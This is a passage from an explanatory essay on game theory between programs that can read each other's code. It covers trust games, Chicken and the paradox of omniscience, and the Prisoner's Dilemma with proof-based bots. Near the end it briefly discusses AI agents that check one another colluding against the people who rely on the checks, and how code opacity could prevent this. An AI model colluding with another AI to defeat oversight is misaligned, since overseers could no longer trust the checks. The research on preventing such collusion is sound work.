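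In equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that chooses Alice's favourite project and sometimes one that chooses his own. Alice needs to know which, because she gets 0 if they choose different projects. If reading reduces Alice's payoff by 2, Bob sends the robot that chooses his own favourite two times in nine. Alice reads 129 times in 130, and otherwise chooses her favourite project without reading. She averages 7.8 and Bob averages 21.7, compared with 1 each without reading.

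This equilibrium is fragile. If Bob chose his own favourite too often, Alice would read every time, and he would then choose it every time. She would know his choice without reading, so she would stop reading, and he would be tempted to defect again. Both would end up staying out. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the partial-trust equilibrium doesn't have this weakness.

### Deciding whether reading helps

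Bob can build infinitely many robots, one for each probability of cooperating, but only a finite number of them matter. In the partial-trust game, it is enough to consider the three that cooperate 88.2, 71.4 and 0 per cent of the time. In larger games, the number of robots to check may grow exponentially with the number of actions available to the read party. How hard it is to find the equilibria with distribution-only reading remains an open problem.

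Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such reading creates an equilibrium better than all the old ones. As with the co-NP-hard question about exact-action reading, there is therefore probably no efficient method that works for every game. The result holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them, or for their combined payoff.

The proof uses a game built around a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. The puzzle gives two groups of people and a list of who in the first group knows whom in the second. The task is to decide whether one can pick *k* people from each group so that everyone picked from the first knows everyone picked from the second.

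In one part of the game, Alice names someone from the first group and Bob names someone from the second. Each gets 1 if the two people know each other. A player who names any one person more than one time in *k* can be exploited, so both must spread their choices over at least *k* people. They can therefore each get 1 in equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution.

The game also contains two trust games, and the players have to coordinate on one of them. Without reading, both players get 0 in the trust games. With reading, Alice can get 1 minus the cost of reading, and Bob can get 1. So if the puzzle has a solution, reading adds nothing to what the players could already achieve, and if it has none, reading makes both better off. Anyone who could tell whether reading helps could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

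### Who wants predictable dice

If Alice could predict the dice, distribution-only reading would become exact-action reading. The table compares the two kinds of reading in this game and in earlier ones, listing the reader's average payoff first. Each entry is for the equilibrium in which the players trade or the reader reads, if one exists.

| Game | Predictable dice | Private dice |
|---|---|---|
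| Trust game, reading costs 2 | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Trust game, free reading | 20, 20 | 0, 33.3 |
| Partial-trust game, reading costs 2 | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| Commitment game, free reading | 1, 2 | 0.67, 2.33 |
| Guessing game with ten numbers, free reading | 1, −1 | −0.8, 0.8 |
| Password game, reading costs 7 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

Alice prefers predictable dice in every game here except the password game. Bob usually prefers private dice, but in the trust game he prefers predictable ones if Alice has to pay to read his program. With private dice, he is tempted to take so much that she won't deal with him at all, so he would give up nearly $20,000 to have predictable dice instead.

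Bob would do even better with crude dice. Suppose his robot has only a ten-sided die, so it can cooperate 90 or 80 per cent of the time but nothing in between. Alice would reject a robot that cooperates 80 per cent of the time, so the lowest rate Bob can use is 90 per cent, which gives her 8 if she trusts the robot. There is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 90 per cent robot 98 per cent of the time and a robot that always defects 2 per cent of the time. Alice reads the robot's program 72 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts the robot without reading it. She averages 5.8 and Bob averages 28, which is more than he would get with no dice.

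### Proving that a program has no dice

If Alice reads a robot and finds that it always cooperates, she can tell that it doesn't use dice to cheat her. But by then she has paid for the reading, and Bob would have done better to send a less honest robot. To restore the deal, he has to convince her before she pays that none of the robots he could send has private dice.

He might agree to run the robot on a computer with no hardware source of randomness and give Alice the seed, the starting number from which ordinary software generates its "random" numbers. If she can predict every draw, he gains nothing by randomising inside the robot. Kovařík and colleagues note that he might then use deterministic robots.

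But a robot can randomize using any input that Alice can't predict. It could steal the loan if a payment arrives in an odd-numbered millisecond, or if the last two digits of tomorrow's share price are below 17. Bob would have to show that no such input can affect whether the robot steals, which is difficult if its job is to react to share prices.

Test runs would not settle the matter either, because a robot that cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time has about a one in six chance of cooperating in all of ten independent runs. Kovařík and colleagues leave to future work the case where the reader can only sample a program's behaviour.

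## Chicken and the division of ten dollars: when the reader loses

In *Chicken*, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants a crash. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) notes that a player cannot escape an insistent opponent by declining to play, because declining amounts to swerving. Refusal therefore gives the opponent exactly what it wants, whereas in the trust game Alice can refuse to deal with a greedy robot, and Bob then gets nothing.

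The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The reader chooses the row, and her rank comes first.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither program can read the other, Chicken has two Nash equilibria in definite actions. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the table gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the driver who commits first to going straight wins. But Zagare (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, points out that nobody moves first in a game where both players choose their strategies before it begins.

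One-way reading in effect makes the read program move first. The reader's best response is to do the opposite of what the code does. The read program therefore gets 4 if it goes straight and 2 if it swerves, so its owner writes "go straight". The reader then has to swerve, even though she can predict the other car perfectly.

### The paradox of omniscience

Brams (2007) calls this the paradox of omniscience. His book *Superior Beings*, first published in 1983, uses game theory to analyze how a superior being such as God would fare against an ordinary person. In Chicken, a person who knows that the being foresees every choice can safely go straight.

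As in the commitment game, reading in secret would not hurt the reader. The being would never crash, and it would get a payoff of 4 against anyone who planned to swerve.

How much the reader loses depends on what would have happened without reading. Kovařík and colleagues write that subsidised reading can be bad, neutral or even good for the reader in games such as Chicken, because these games generally have a third equilibrium in which both players randomise and both do worse than in either of the others. The third equilibrium is that bad in some of their examples, but not in Chicken. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, each driver in Chicken's third equilibrium swerves half the time and averages 2.5. Even with a crash in a quarter of games, that is better than the 2 the reader gets by always giving way. So compared with the equilibria of ordinary Chicken, reading never helps her, and it hurts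 her unless she was going to swerve anyway.

### Dividing ten dollars

A bargaining game has the same problem. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither receives anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) credits the game to Slepnev and has a human play it against an agent that can fully simulate the human. The agent follows updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory.

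The human doesn't know how the agent works, but needs to know only that it is a very good predictor. The human writes 9, the agent foresees this, and its best reply is to write 1. Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable", because better prediction leaves the agent with less.

The human demands only 9 because a demand for all ten dollars would leave the agent with nothing, whatever number it wrote. The agent would then have no reason to write 0 rather than a number that left the human with nothing too.

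*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces the sum to three dollars. The read party now writes 2 and the predictor writes 1, and asking for 2 is the better choice as long as the predictor is right more than half the time. Commenters recognised the game as closely related to Chicken, and one summed up the older result by saying that God loses at Chicken.

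Another commenter compared it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or refuses. The proposer normally has the advantage, since a player who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. But suppose the proposer can read the responder's program, and the program refuses anything below $9. The proposer then offers $9 and keeps $1. A spoken threat to refuse $8 would not be credible, but here the proposer can see that the program will refuse it.

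### A reader who never gives way

The reader's owner also submits a program in advance, so she could write "go straight whatever the code says". Against a program that swerves, this does as well as doing the opposite of what the code says:

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Do the opposite** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Go straight regardless** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the reader's program goes straight regardless, the read party gets 2 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so it swerves. The reader then gets 4 and can't do better. This is a Nash equilibrium, and so is the case where the reader plays "do the opposite" and the read party plays "go straight". A reader who is free not to look can get the same 4 by going straight without opening the file.

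We can find every equilibrium of this kind in any game, provided that reading is free and reveals the exact action, and that the players don't randomise. A reader's program *f* assigns a row *f*(*b*) to every column *b* she might find in the code. As before, *u*(*a*, *b*) is the read party's payoff. For *f* and a column *b*\* to form an equilibrium, two conditions must hold.

1. The row *f*(*b*\*) is a best response to *b*\*. Otherwise the reader would change her reply to the code she actually finds.
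2. For every other column *b*, *u*(*f*(*b*\*), *b*\*) ≥ *u*(*f*(*b*), *b*). Otherwise the read party would switch to *b*.

The second condition depends on how the reader's program would reply to code that it never meets in equilibrium. Those replies cost her nothing, so she can make each one as harsh as possible, choosing the row that minimises *u*(*a*, *b*). The most the read party can then get by switching is the best of these minimum payoffs. An outcome (*a*\*, *b*\*) is therefore possible in equilibrium exactly when *a*\* is a best response to *b*\* and

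*u*(*a*\*, *b*\*) ≥ max over *b* of min over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*).

The right side is the payoff the read party can guarantee itself with a definite action, whatever the reader does. In Chicken it is 2, because a driver who swerves gets at least 2.

The table shows the results of this rule in four games, alongside the results when the reader must best-respond to any code she finds. The reader's payoff is listed first.

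| Game | Read party's guarantee | Nash equilibrium outcomes | Outcome with credible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2 | 4, 2 and 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Commitment game | 1 | 2, 1 and 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Alice and Bobble, free inspection | 0 | 25, 25 and 0, 0 | 25, 25 |
| Ten dollars | 0 | Every split of the $10, or nothing for both | 1, 9 (or 0, 10) |

In the ten-dollar game, Nash equilibrium rules out almost no outcomes. A reader's program that writes 5 if the read party's code writes 5, and 10 otherwise, supports an even split. A reader's program that always writes 9 leaves the read party with 1. The read party gets its favourite outcome only if the reader must give credible responses. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

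### Why an unread reader cannot show its resolve

A good argument supports the assumption even when the reader's owner chooses her program in advance. "Do the opposite" earns her the same as "go straight regardless" if the other program swerves, and more if it doesn't. Her choice can't influence the read party, which never sees her code. So if she thinks there is any chance of meeting a program that goes straight, she should submit "do the opposite". The read party's owner can work this out and write "go straight".

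Only the read party can show its opponent that it won't back down. One LessWrong commenter asked why the predictor in the ten-dollar game doesn't modify itself to always write 9. It could, but a human who can't see the change will still write 9, and both will get nothing.

The argument is weaker when a crash is very bad, because the read party then has to be nearly certain that the reader will give way. Let *r* be the probability that the reader does the opposite of what she reads; otherwise, she goes straight regardless. The read party gets 2 if it swerves and an average of 4*r* + (1 − *r*) if it goes straight, so it should go straight if *r* is above 1/3. If a crash is worth −100 instead of 1, it should go straight only if *r* is above 102/104, or about 98 per cent. If two readers in a hundred go straight regardless, a read party that can't tell which ones they are should therefore swerve.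 The flexible readers then get 4 too, without having to show that they would go straight.

A reader who plays many opponents might build a reputation for stubbornness by accepting a few crashes, provided that later opponents hear about them. Her known preferences might also make her resistance credible. If everyone knows she would rather get nothing than accept less than $4, the read party's best demand is $6. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about a God who wants to punish greed, and noted that such a God is playing a game with different payoffs.

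The reader could also publish her code, but then access would no longer be one-way. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studies Chicken between programs that learn from experience. When neither program took account of the other's learning, one ended up always going straight and the other always yielding, and small differences in their starting parameters determined which one yielded. When they did take account of it, one program could get the other to yield by moving towards going straight unconditionally. If both sides can show resolve, they again compete to show it first.

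### Objections to the paradox

Some LessWrong commenters thought that the predictor was a distraction. A player who shows its move and leaves the room gets the same advantage, and Schelling had explained long before why publicly giving up options can help a player. They were right, and this makes the result less mysterious. Reading still matters because it exposes a move that the read party could not otherwise show.

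Another objection was that the human in the ten-dollar game is also a perfect predictor, since the human correctly foresees that the agent will write 1. The reply was that the human has not examined the agent and has only inferred this from its known accuracy. Both points are right. If a reader always best-responds, anyone who knows her payoffs can easily predict her, even if her code is secret.

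In a third dispute, one commenter observed that a rock resting on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver at Chicken, so stupidity can be an advantage. Others replied that a rock can't win anything, because it has nothing to lose. The two sides don't conflict when the players are programs, because a program that always goes straight is as inflexible as the rock, but its owner has preferences and collects the payoff.

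Brams proposed a way out of his own paradox in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of *Superior Beings*. He treats the players' first choices as a starting point from which they can move and countermove. Suppose both drivers begin by swerving. If the reader switches to going straight, the other driver can switch too. The reader then faces a crash and goes back to swerving, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If she looks that far ahead, she keeps swerving, and both drivers get 3.

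This solution requires the players to pass through a crash unharmed. That may be reasonable for two governments exchanging threats, but cars that have collided can't move on to a better outcome, and neither can programs that each act once. Even when players can make such moves, Brams found a second paradox of omniscience, which affects six games. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues against Brams that the paradox has no resolution in what he calls normal games, and that other divine properties also put a player at a disadvantage in them. Jordan's conclusion is right for programs that act once.

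One might also object that a real God would change the rules. Brams doesn't claim otherwise. According to *Playing with God*, Open magazine's review of his later book *Divine Games*, he says early on that the superior being's powers are not absolute.

### When prediction produces a compromise

Brams and Kilgour count 78 different games in which each of two players has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties. In 21 of them, one outcome is best for both players. The other 57, including Chicken, are *conflict games*.

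The paradox of omniscience occurs in six of these, which are the only conflict games with two equilibria in definite actions. Each player's favourite outcome is one of the two equilibria, so the read party can commit to its part in its own favourite, and the reader's best response is to play her part in it. In some of the six games she still gets her second-best outcome, but in Chicken she gets her third-best.

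Brams's chapter mentions two more games in which the reader gets her third-best outcome and the read party gets its second-best, although both would prefer a different one. They can't reach it because if the reader found code that made it possible, she would take her own best outcome instead. Like Alice with Bob's password, she would gain from being able to promise not to do this.

In eight other conflict games, Brams and Kilgour find that good prediction leads to an outcome that is at least second-best for both players and that is not an equilibrium without prediction. Five of the eight have no equilibrium in definite actions, and the other three have a single equilibrium that is worse for both players. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, the prediction has to be right more than half the time in the first group and more than three quarters of the time in the second.

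They use one of the five to model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union, the read party, can withdraw its nuclear missiles from Cuba or keep them there. The United States, the reader, can blockade the island or bomb the missiles.

| | Withdraw | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Blockade** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Air strike** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

The Soviet ranks are the same as the read party's in Chicken. Holding back is worth 3 or 2, and pressing ahead is worth 4 or 1. The games differ only in what the reader wants to do in reply:

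| Game | If the read party holds back | If the read party presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Reader goes straight: 4, 2 | Reader swerves: 2, 4 |
| Missile crisis | Reader blockades: 3, 3 | Reader bombs: 4, 1 |
| Iran and Israel | Reader doesn't attack: 4, 3 | Reader attacks: 3, 2 |

In Chicken, the read party presses ahead because the reader exploits restraint and yields to pressure. The read party holds back in the other eight games, where the reader rewards restraint and resists pressure. The last row shows one of the three games with a single bad equilibrium. Brams and Kilgour use it to model the dispute that preceded the 2015 nuclear agreement, with Israel as the reader and Iran deciding whether to develop nuclear weapons.

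In the missile game, the reader doesn't need the assumption of credible responses. The Soviet Union can guarantee itself 2 by withdrawing, and gets only 1 if it keeps the missiles and the United States bombs them, so by the earlier rule the compromise is the only equilibrium outcome. Without reading, both sides would randomise and average 2.5, again treating the ranks as payoffs. The outcome of the Iranian game is less certain, because "attack regardless" against "develop" is also a Nash equilibrium.

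### Was the missile crisis a prediction game?

Several analysts have modelled the Cuban missile crisis as Chicken. Brams and Kilgour think this model gets American preferences wrong. President Kennedy offered to lift the blockade if the missiles left, which suggests he preferred a compromise to bombing a retreating opponent. His brother Robert said that if the Soviets didn't remove the bases, the United States would, which suggests the Americans preferred an air strike to giving in. This evidence is weaker than it looks, particularly Robert's threat, because a player who hoped to win at Chicken would make the same threat.

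Their model does explain the compromise, which is hard to explain with ordinary Chicken because 3, 3 is not an equilibrium there. Zagare reports a consensus that the crisis ended in a bargain. The Soviets withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey.

The evidence that the United States predicted the Soviet choice is thin. Brams and Kilgour themselves say that Kennedy predicted, "or at least" hoped, that a blockade would be enough. They report that he put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, and that the Soviets had four times as many troops in Cuba as American intelligence had estimated. Kennedy announced the blockade before the Soviets decided what to do, so they were responding to a move they could see. In *We Haven’t Got But One More Day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019)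 keep the Chicken interpretation but spread the game over time, and argue that both sides lost control of the risk of war.

The Soviet decision to install the missiles fits the theory better. Soviet leaders expected that the United States would probably accept the missiles once they were in place. Khrushchev told his son that Kennedy would make a fuss and then agree. Committing first would have been a sound plan against a reader with a Chicken player's preferences, but if Brams and Kilgour are right about what the Americans wanted, they did not have those preferences.

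## The Prisoner's Dilemma: why one-way reading is not enough

Committing first works in Chicken because the reader's best response depends on the code she finds. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma* her best response is always the same, so committing first cannot change it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess.

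The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also gives a simpler example, a trade. Rose owns a red cap and Bill a blue one. Each prefers the other's colour, but would most like to have both caps and least like to have none. Each must either hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Both prefer a swap to no swap, but each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does. In the table, Rose is the reader and her payoff comes first.

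| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Why the read party has nothing to buy

Suppose that Rose's program can read Bill's, and that both then act simultaneously. If Bill's program is going to hand over his cap, Rose gets 5 by keeping hers and 3 by giving it up. If his program is going to keep the cap, she gets 1 by keeping hers and 0 by giving it up. Bill can't change this by randomising. If his program cooperates with probability *q*, defecting gives Rose

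5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*,

and cooperating gives her 3*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, so she defects against every program he could write. Bill then averages 1 − *q*, which is highest when *q* is zero. Both programs defect and each owner gets 1, exactly as if neither program could read the other.

In the commitment game's notation, BR(*b*) is "defect" for every *b*. Bill therefore chooses a column with the row already fixed, and he gains nothing by cooperating.

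Reading Bill's code has zero value of information for Rose too, because she would defect against either action. This holds however accurate the reading is, and whether or not Bill's program has private dice.

The result also holds without the assumption of credible responses, which determined the winner in Chicken. The rule we used to find every equilibrium of that game leaves only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the reader has to defect and the read party can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting.

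### The farmer who helps first

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described a version of the problem in which the players take turns. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but once the first farmer's harvest is in, he has no selfish reason to return the favour. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose their harvests.

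With one-way access and simultaneous moves, Rose's program in effect sees Bill's move before choosing its own. This puts Bill in the position of the farmer who helps first. Rose may not return the favour, and her access to his code doesn't prevent that.

Rose could submit any of four programs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for the player who moves second:

| Rose's program | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
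|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Imitate** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Do the opposite** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

If Bill knew that Rose had submitted "imitate", he would cooperate and get 3 instead of 1. But if he is going to cooperate, she does better with "always defect", and he can't see which program she has chosen.

Bill doesn't need to be confident that she will imitate him, though. Suppose a share *r* of readers imitate and the rest always defect. Cooperating gives Bill 3*r* on average and defecting gives him 1, so he should cooperate if more than a third of readers imitate. Gauthier's constrained maximisers would imitate, and a society with enough of them could sustain cooperation under one-way access. But selfish readers would get 5 while imitators got 3, so readers would gain by undermining the arrangement.

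### What changes when both programs can read

*CliqueBot* is the program mentioned earlier that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If Rose and Bill both submit it, each gets 3. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's copy defects and he gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. But the programs must match character for character, so an extra space in Bill's file would make both defect, even if he intended to cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues considered the test too fragile for practical use.

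*DupocBot* ("defect unless proof of cooperation") chooses its move by what the other program will do, however that program is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines it as a program that searches every string of up to *k* characters for a valid proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. When DupocBot meets its own copy, the reasoning looks circular, since it will cooperate only if it first proves that its copy will. *Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy,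 DupocBot would find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists when *k* is large, so both copies find it and cooperate. An owner who switches to a program that defects gets at most 1, so this too is an equilibrium.

Critch and colleagues point out that a proof limit of ten characters is too short to prove even that a program which always defects will defect. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. DupocBot is therefore useful for proving theorems about cooperation, but nobody could run it as written.

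CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, seems kinder but does worse. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, two copies of CupodBot each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and in their proof system the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs therefore take opposite actions when they meet. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

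Rose could also submit DupocBot under one-way access, and it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. But since Bill can't see it, she would do better to replace it with "always defect". Two-way access removes that advantage because his program would detect the replacement and respond. Both owners submitting "always defect" is still an equilibrium, though, since neither gains by changing alone.

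### One layer of conditions fails and two succeed

Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the self-recognising BASIC program) studied conditional strategies in his 1971 theory of *metagames*. He started with an ordinary game and added layers. In each new layer, one player may choose a rule that gives a response to each option the other player has in the layer below.

Adding one layer to the Prisoner's Dilemma produces the game with Rose's four programs, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A second layer lets the other player choose among sixteen rules for responding to those programs. One of these rules cooperates if Rose's program is "imitate" and defects against the other three. If the other player uses this rule and Rose imitates, both cooperate and get 3, and neither gains by switching. Rose would meet defection with any other program and get at most 1, and the other player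 would get 1 by defecting against "imitate".

In *Prisoner's dilemma*, Howard (1976) called his solution descriptive rather than normative, so he wasn't claiming that it tells players to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two questions: how the players would decide how many layers to use and which of them should imitate, and why anyone should trust a declared intention to imitate if the other player could gain by ignoring it. These are serious objections when the players are people forming intentions, but for programs the order of play can settle the first and fixed code the second.

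### When the read program answers the reader's move

Suppose Rose still reads Bill's program but now has to move first, and his program sees her move before it replies. Bill's program then responds to Rose's move, and Rose responds to Bill's program, which gives the two layers Howard needed. In Hume's story, Rose is now the farmer who helps first, and she can check that her neighbour's program will return the favour.

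Bill's program can contain any of the four rules that Rose had before, and she chooses her best move against the one she finds.

| Bill's program | Rose's best move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 5, 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 5, 0 |
| Copy her move | Cooperate | 3, 3 |

Bill therefore writes "copy her move", and both get 3. Rose's replies in the table match those of the rule in Howard's equilibrium, and all are credible. One-way reading is now enough, provided the code she reads is the code that runs. Otherwise, once she has cooperated, Bill would gain 2 by swapping in a program that defects.

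Private dice let him keep most of the gain without any swap. Suppose his program always answers defection with defection, but answers cooperation with cooperation only with probability *p*. Rose gets 3*p* on average if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she is willing to cooperate as long as *p* is at least 1/3. Bill then averages

3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*.

At *p* = 1/3 he gets about 4.33 and Rose gets 1, the same as if she had defected. A slightly higher *p* breaks the tie in his favour. No program can get him more than 4.33, because Rose can always secure 1 by defecting. If reading lowers her payoff even slightly, she won't read, as in the trust game with private dice, and both will defect again.

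Exact-action reading takes this advantage away. Rose then sees how the program will answer each of her moves this time, dice included. If it is going to answer cooperation with defection, she defects and both get 1. Bill's average becomes

3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*,

which is highest at *p* = 1, so he goes back to copying her move every time.

If exact-action reading lowers Rose's payoff by *c*, the deal can survive in the same way as Alice and Bobble's. Bill gains 2 by submitting "always defect" if Rose cooperates without reading, and loses 2 if she reads, so she reads half the time and cooperates without reading the other half. Catching a defector raises her payoff by 1, so Bill submits one with probability *c*. When *c* is 0.1, Rose averages 2.7 and Bill averages 3. This equilibrium disappears when *c* exceeds 2/3, because Rose would then rather defect without reading. As in Alice's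 game, there is also an equilibrium without reading for every positive *c*, and in this game both players defect in that equilibrium.

### Programs that see each other imperfectly

So far each program has seen either all of the other's code or none of it. Duclaux and colleagues' framework also covers the cases in between. The owners choose programs from a finite list, and each program receives a *belief* about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program on the list. A player's transparency map determines which belief its program receives for each program the opponent might submit. For example, a map that doesn't separate CliqueBot from DupocBot produces the same belief for both.

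They define undetectable deviations in these terms. A player has them if, for every program *π* it might submit, every belief *μ* its program might receive and every action *x*, the list contains a program *ρ* such that

1. the opponent's program receives the same belief about *ρ* as about *π*, and
2. *ρ* plays *x* when it receives the belief *μ*.

In a game with two actions, a player can always deviate unseen only if every group of programs that the opponent can't tell apart contains at least two programs. If the opponent can sort eight programs into five or more groups, at least one group has a single member, so the player can't always deviate unseen.

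The theorem that undetectable deviations on both sides reduce the game to the ordinary one has a short proof. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's action is not a best response to the other's. That player could substitute a lookalike program that plays a best response. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would do better by switching, which contradicts equilibrium. Each action must therefore be a best response to the other, so the actions form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

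The proof treats the players one at a time, so if only one of them has undetectable deviations, that player's action must still be a best response. Duclaux and colleagues don't apply this to one-way access, but the implication is easy to infer. Nobody sees the reader's code, so she always has undetectable deviations, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma her only best response is to defect. The read party then gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. This argument doesn't cover the game in which Bill's program sees Rose's move, because programs in the framework respond only to beliefs about code.

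### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The programs were DupocBot, CupodBot, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and four that run the opponent against simple test programs and base their action on the result.

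When both programs are fully transparent, some equilibria have complete cooperation, some have complete defection, and one has mutual cooperation in 11 out of 18 encounters. To see which kind populations would reach, the team simulated 1,000 of them with random starting mixtures, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 ended in complete cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When the team added two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot and cooperate with everything else, 97.5 per cent of populations still reached complete cooperation.

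The researchers then blurred what the programs could see. Their maps gave the most probability to the true opponent and to programs similar to it, in either behaviour or code structure. A transparency level of 0.4 means the signal removes 40 per cent of the uncertainty about which of the eight programs the opponent is. Each program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which complete cooperation was an equilibrium.

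| Probability required before cooperating | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. When programs required 80 per cent and the map used behaviour, mutual defection was the only outcome at a level of 0.47, but every simulated population reached complete cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, nearly all populations ended in defection, although in three narrow ranges they cycled without settling.

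The sharp thresholds depend partly on the assumption that certain proofs are too long for DupocBot to find. These proofs show that a search for another proof fails. How long they have to be is an unsolved problem in logic, and some encounters involving DupocBot depend on the answer. If the proofs are short enough for DupocBot to find, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear in some separate ranges of low transparency.

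In all these experiments both players have the same map, so the results cover the case where both become more transparent together. If only the reader saw the other program more clearly, while her own code stayed hidden, she would still do better by always defecting, and mutual defection would remain the only outcome at every level of transparency.

That is useful when cooperation is unwelcome. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents whose job is to check one another, and there mutual cooperation means collusion against the people who rely on the checks. If the agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma and act simultaneously, hiding one agent's code from the other should be enough to prevent collusion, even if the first can read all of the other's code.

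### Watching a simulation together

Two programs can also cooperate without reading each other's code. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that runs both programs in a simulated Prisoner's Dilemma and shows them the result before they act. A single simulation doesn't help. After watching it, the programs know they are in the real game, where nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect.

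The recursive version lets the simulated programs observe a simulation too, and so on at each lower level. To end the chain, the device rejects each request for a further simulation with some small probability, such as one per cent. A program that has observed several simulations now can't determine whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that others are observing. Each program can then cooperate unless it has observed the other defect at a lower level.

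With Rose and Bill's payoffs, a program that defects gains its owner 2 if it is in the real game. If it is in a simulation, the programs watching will defect in response, and its owner gets 1 instead of 3. When the device refuses one request in a hundred, the chance of being in the real game is one in a hundred, so defecting lowers the owner's expected payoff. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the device refuses no more than half of all requests.

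The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the same game with no fixed end, with the deepest simulation as the first round. It therefore has the many equilibria of repeated games, including unfair ones. For example, one program could defect whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten, and defect from then on if the other does not cooperate in those rounds.

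## Blockchain contracts: public code that binds its owner

Rose can rely on Bill's "copy her move" only if he can't replace it after she has read it. Blockchains partly solve this problem. A *blockchain* is a public ledger maintained by many computers, so that no single person can rewrite it. Some blockchains also store and run programs, which Nick Szabo named *smart contracts* in the 1990s. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide from the Ethereum blockchain, compares them to vending machines, which release a snack when given the right money, without needing an employee.

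A smart contract has an address on the ledger and can hold money. Anyone can read its code and its stored data. Once deployed, it runs as written, and normally even its author can't change it.

A public blockchain contract meets two of the four conditions for leadership well, because the code that others can read is the code that runs, and its owner knows they can read it. The other two conditions depend on the readers, who must read and understand the code and then best-respond to it. They may not best-respond if they are bound by contracts of their own.

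### How an owner can escape

OpenZeppelin's *Proxy Upgrade Pattern* describes a way to update a contract's behaviour. Users send requests to a proxy contract, which forwards them to a second contract containing the rules. Neither contract's code changes, but whoever controls the proxy can point it at a different second contract. If Bill controls the proxy, he can switch to "always defect" after Rose has cooperated. Rose can check beforehand whether the proxy allows this, because its code is public too.

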